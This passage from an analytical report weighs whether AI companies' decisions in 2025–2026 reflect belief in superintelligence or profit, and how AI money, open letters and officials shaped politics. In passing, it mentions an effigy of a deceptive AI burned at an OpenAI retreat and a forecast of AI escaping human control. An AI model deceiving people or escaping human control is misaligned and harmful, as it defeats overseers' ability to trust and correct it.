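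Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has stopped one training run but not its research, so much of the work that leads to more powerful models continues. The small effect also suggests that the company gave up little of its technical lead.

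In a second measure that may matter more, Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Because the wait recurs with every new model, it has a larger effect than a longer one-time wait, but it would also be harder to sustain in a close race.

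After the earlier pause, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed slowdowns that others could predict and verify, not just "ad hoc decisions". The November delay is another ad hoc decision, since Anthropic can end it at any time and no rival has to follow.

National rivalry limits how much delay Amodei will accept. He rules out a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week wait fits within that lead. If rivalry with China sets the limit, Anthropic should become less willing to wait as Chinese models catch up.

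Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, too late to attract buyers for the offering. That makes it less likely that the announcement was meant to impress investors, though a good reputation still helps the company with hiring and with governments. Concern about dangerous AI remains the simplest explanation for why the company chose to take a loss, but the loss was small enough that other motives could also explain it.

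### What insiders have written and said

Private papers are some of the best evidence of what executives want. Greg Brockman of OpenAI kept a journal that became public through Musk's lawsuit. In 2017, while the founders argued over control of the company, he wrote: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He had no audience to impress, so the entry is strong evidence that he cared about money. It is little evidence of how much he cared about AGI, since people can want both.

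No academic ethnography has followed the leaders of a major AI company as they made decisions like these, and the closest substitutes are by journalists. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI for a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. She reported that employees' pay depended partly on how well they had absorbed the company's charter, which gave them a financial reason to sound like believers. For her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, she interviewed about 260 people, including about 90 current and former OpenAI staff. The book describes Sutskever burning a wooden effigy at a staff retreat to represent an AI that had turned out to be deceptive, and talking of a bunker where the scientists would shelter before releasing AGI. No investors were at the ceremony to be impressed, which suggests that his belief was sincere. But Sutskever was the most fervent person at the company, and he has since left.

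Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent time at Anthropic in 2023, shortly before it released its second model. He found engineers who worried constantly about what they were building, one of whom had trouble sleeping. Anthropic had invited him and had an interest in appearing conscientious, but it would be difficult to coach so many people to seem anxious. The company still released the model on schedule, which shows that sincere worry can coexist with ordinary commercial behaviour.

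People leaving AI companies have sometimes risked money for their convictions. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He did not know that OpenAI would later let departing staff keep their shares. Kokotajlo, who has firm views about slowing down AI development, now runs the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind Lifland's verdict on Anthropic. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned a month after Kokotajlo and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

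Both men passed the cost test themselves but concluded that their company had not. Departures may also change a company. If the employees most worried about superintelligence keep leaving, those who remain will be less worried about it on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

### Who has to believe for the money to flow?

AI now attracts far more money than it did when the singularitarian movement began. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. SpaceX had aimed to raise $75 billion in June, partly to pay for AI computing, at a price that Fortune (2026) gives as $135 a share. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported in November that its quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, with a profit of $65.3 billion, according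 to Xinhua. That profit is about a thousand times what MIRI took in from 2010 to 2024. In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment.

Very few of the people supplying this money need to believe in a singularity. Take an investor who bought Anthropic at $1.75 trillion and wants a return of 12% a year. After five years the company must be worth about $3.1 trillion. If it then keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors pay 25 times its profit, it needs revenue of about $490 billion a year:

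$3.1 trillion ÷ (0.25 × 25) ≈ $490 billion

That revenue is seven or eight times what the company was on course for in August 2026, and falls between Alphabet's and Amazon's 2025 revenues. The investor has to expect the company to become one of the most successful in history, but doesn't have to expect it to build a superintelligence.

Investing in SpaceX takes more faith. Its shares rose 19% on the first day, valuing the company at $2.2 trillion, and Fortune (2026) called its investors "true believers". To justify that valuation on the same assumptions, it needs revenue of about $620 billion in five years, 33 times its 2025 revenue. But the investors were betting that Musk would capture a huge market, and someone can believe in him without having an opinion about AGI.

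Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, is a sceptic, although his company had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by February 2025. That month he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would look for faster economic growth instead. Many other investors have made no judgement, because pension and index funds buy shares in large companies automatically.

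Belief in superintelligence may still matter indirectly, because the companies buy so much from one another. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would take nearly a quarter of the revenue Anthropic was on course to earn. SpaceX spends its money on chips, and Nvidia's shareholders count those sales as proof of demand. If Anthropic could raise money only because some investors expected superintelligence, part of Nvidia's profit would also depend on that expectation, even though Nvidia's shareholders did not hold it. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

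Control matters more than the number of believers, because a few believers who control companies can decide what investors' money builds. Musk owns 42% of SpaceX but has more than 85% of the votes, and Zuckerberg's special shares give him similar control over Meta. A believer in that position can spend the money of millions of people who have never thought about a singularity.

### Which explanation fits which case

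| Decision | Best explanation | How firmly the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks for the AGI clause, 2019 | Belief | Fairly firmly, though the clause cost OpenAI little |
| OpenAI gives up the clause, 2026 | Profit | Firmly |
| The board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Distrust, which belief made more urgent | Fairly firmly |
| Staff bring Altman back, 2023 | Money, loyalty or belief | Cannot decide |
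| Meta sets up its laboratory, 2025 | Fear of competitors | Fairly firmly |
| SpaceX's claims about AI, 2026 | Profit and attracting investors | Fairly firmly |
| Anthropic drops its promise, February 2026 | Competitors, profit or belief that it is the safest builder | Cannot decide |
| Anthropic delays a model, November 2026 | Belief that powerful AI is dangerous | Weakly, because the cost was small |

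Other factors explain each of these decisions better than national rivalry does. Executives mention rivalry mainly as a reason not to stop, and it is hard to distinguish from the other reasons to continue.

Decisions that cost the companies more money would settle some of the open cases. If Anthropic extended its delay while a rival overtook it, profit would no longer be a plausible motive. If OpenAI decided that a competitor was close to AGI and offered to help it, as its charter promises, that would be strong evidence that the charter guides its decisions.

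## How do supporters and opponents of superintelligence try to sway governments?

In 2026, supporters and opponents of superintelligence both paid for election campaigns, published open letters and proposed laws. Most of the election money had little to do with superintelligence. Each side has at times had allies in the US government.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but these can include non-profits that keep their own donors secret. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

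The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of election filings, shows that the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. In April, the network had claimed that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check the difference because one affiliate is a non-profit that does not name its donors.

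Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. By 1 December its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and its Republican arm $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). About four-fifths of what the network's committees had raised by the end of September came from a non-profit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors either. Anthropic has disclosed giving the non-profit $20 million, but the company barred the money's use in elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The gift may still have helped the network's campaigns indirectly, by paying for other work and freeing other donors' money.

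Some donors gave to Public First's committees openly. Dario Amodei gave $1 million (Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026)), and Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, gave about $600,000 in all.

The table shows how candidates fared in six races. The figures come from the filings and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
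|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores; Public First: $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
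| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most powerful AI models. Leading the Future defeated him, but he came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat may still have frightened other legislators, which is one purpose of such spending.

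Win rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved, because committees can raise them by backing candidates who are sure to win. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also preferred safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

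Losses can also mislead, because 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans. Only 3% of the money that the main super PAC for Senate Republicans spent on the general election backed winners, compared with 100% for its Democratic counterpart (PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026)). Graham's defeat is somewhat better evidence that AI was unpopular, since Trump had won her state by 18 points and her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

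### Musk's half-billion

Elon Musk gave $486 million to super PACs, more than any other donor and about six times what all the AI super PACs spent (Political Wire, *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs*, 2026). By mid-October he had given $216 million to his own America PAC and $168 million to the main fund for Senate Republicans (Mesa, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, 2026). More than $200 million went towards electing Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas, but he lost by ten points to James Talarico, who used Musk's spending against Paxton in an advertisement (Gioino, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, 2026).

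Little connects this money to superintelligence. MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) describes the aim as saving Republican majorities in Congress, and Musk attacked Talarico over immigration. A friendly Congress would also help SpaceX, including its AI business, but it would help any company with large government contracts.

### Belief or ordinary lobbying?

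Meta's spending looks like ordinary lobbying. The company has put over $65 million into at least four super PACs, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. Mark Zuckerberg believes in superintelligence, but any large technology company facing new state laws would have reason to spend this way.

Most of Leading the Future's money probably belongs in the same category. The network copied Fairshake's methods and shares a strategist with it. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116.4 million to federal races, more than half of it to groups or candidates other than Leading the Future. Their firm invests in both AI and cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency has nothing to do with superintelligence. Donors to the pro-AI committees say they want to stop the United States from losing to China (Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026)), a goal that does not require a belief in superintelligence.

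The network's advertisements reveal little about its donors' beliefs. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The network evidently wanted friendly legislators from either party and was willing to campaign on issues other than AI to get them elected.

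Brockman's motives are harder to separate, because he runs a company that says it is building superintelligence, and he would gain from light regulation whether or not he believes the company will succeed.

The motives of Public First's donors are also hard to separate. Leike left a senior job at OpenAI over safety before he gave money to politicians, so concern about AI probably explains his gifts. But Anthropic could benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and treats all of it as an attempt to buy favourable policy. This approach is reasonable for a study of money in politics, but it cannot show which donors would have given without a financial interest.

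The two networks' positions are also closer than their advertising suggests. Both accept some safeguards, and neither campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They mainly disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones.

### Letters and statements

In a different campaign, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 other people later signed.

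Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House and later joined OpenAI, replied that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It leaves out who would enforce the ban and how anyone would recognise a consensus. But either Bannon or Rice would probably not have signed a more detailed text, and the purpose was to show how broad the opposition was. Because the ban is conditional, people who hope for a safe superintelligence one day could sign the statement too.

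"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees, urged the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him. The letter may have made it easier for the executives to take this position by showing them that many of their staff were worried, but nobody has shown that it changed their minds.

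Amodei turned his call into proposals for legislation in November. He wanted the law to require:

- risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models
- independent evaluators inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant a company was trying to get rules written for its own benefit. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025.

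The charge fits the first two proposals best. If assessments and testing cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of the annual revenue it was on course for in August 2026, while a company with revenue of $100 million would pay 20%. Congress could avoid much of this disparity by exempting small companies. The charge fits the power to block training less well, because that power would first threaten the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. The waiting period would also restrict Anthropic, though a leader loses less when its rivals have to wait too. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks himself still held stakes in hundreds of companies connected with AI, although he denied any conflict of interest.

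Anthropic faced the opposite complaint on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

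The two camps could sign the same statement for opposite reasons. Safety researchers want Anthropic to stop racing, while accelerationists resent its campaign for regulation. The statement shows wide distrust of the company but no agreement about what it should do. The Center's director also advises xAI, an Anthropic competitor, so readers have reason to examine the charge carefully.

### Allies in government

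People worried about superintelligence had more access under President Joe Biden. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, helped draft Biden's executive order on AI that year. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In 2024 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on controlling advanced AI, became head of AI safety at the government's new AI Safety Institute.

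Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He made Sacks, a venture capitalist, his "AI and crypto czar", and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, a senior adviser on AI. Vice-President JD Vance had worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel had given $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Musk spent several months leading Trump's drive to cut government spending. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, planned to align itself with Sacks's position on regulation (Fortune (2025)).

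These appointments gave the technology industry a great deal of access, but they did not put believers in superintelligence in charge of AI policy. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong. He wanted little regulation partly because he thought the danger was exaggerated.

Critics of the AI race could still get officials' attention. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues that described how AI might escape human control. When the interviewer asked about pausing AI development, Vance worried that China would continue.

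### What the campaigns changed

The clearest results are in state law. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a weakened version of the RAISE Act that December, six months before Bores lost his primary. Both laws make companies more open about risks, but neither prevents anyone from building superintelligence.

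Opponents of state regulation have had less success in Congress than in the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI safety groups share the credit with child-safety campaigners, musicians and Republican governors, who also opposed the freeze. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future was still seeking a single set of national rules at the time of the midterms.

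It is harder to tell why companies change their conduct. Anthropic announced its training delay twelve days after the statement calling it unsafe, but Amodei had been asking for a slowdown since September. Investors seem to have ignored the statement, since Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading.

Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Many objected because of electricity costs and the effect on their neighbourhoods. If such votes make computing power scarce, they could slow AI down more than the statements about superintelligence have, although companies can build in places that welcome data centres.
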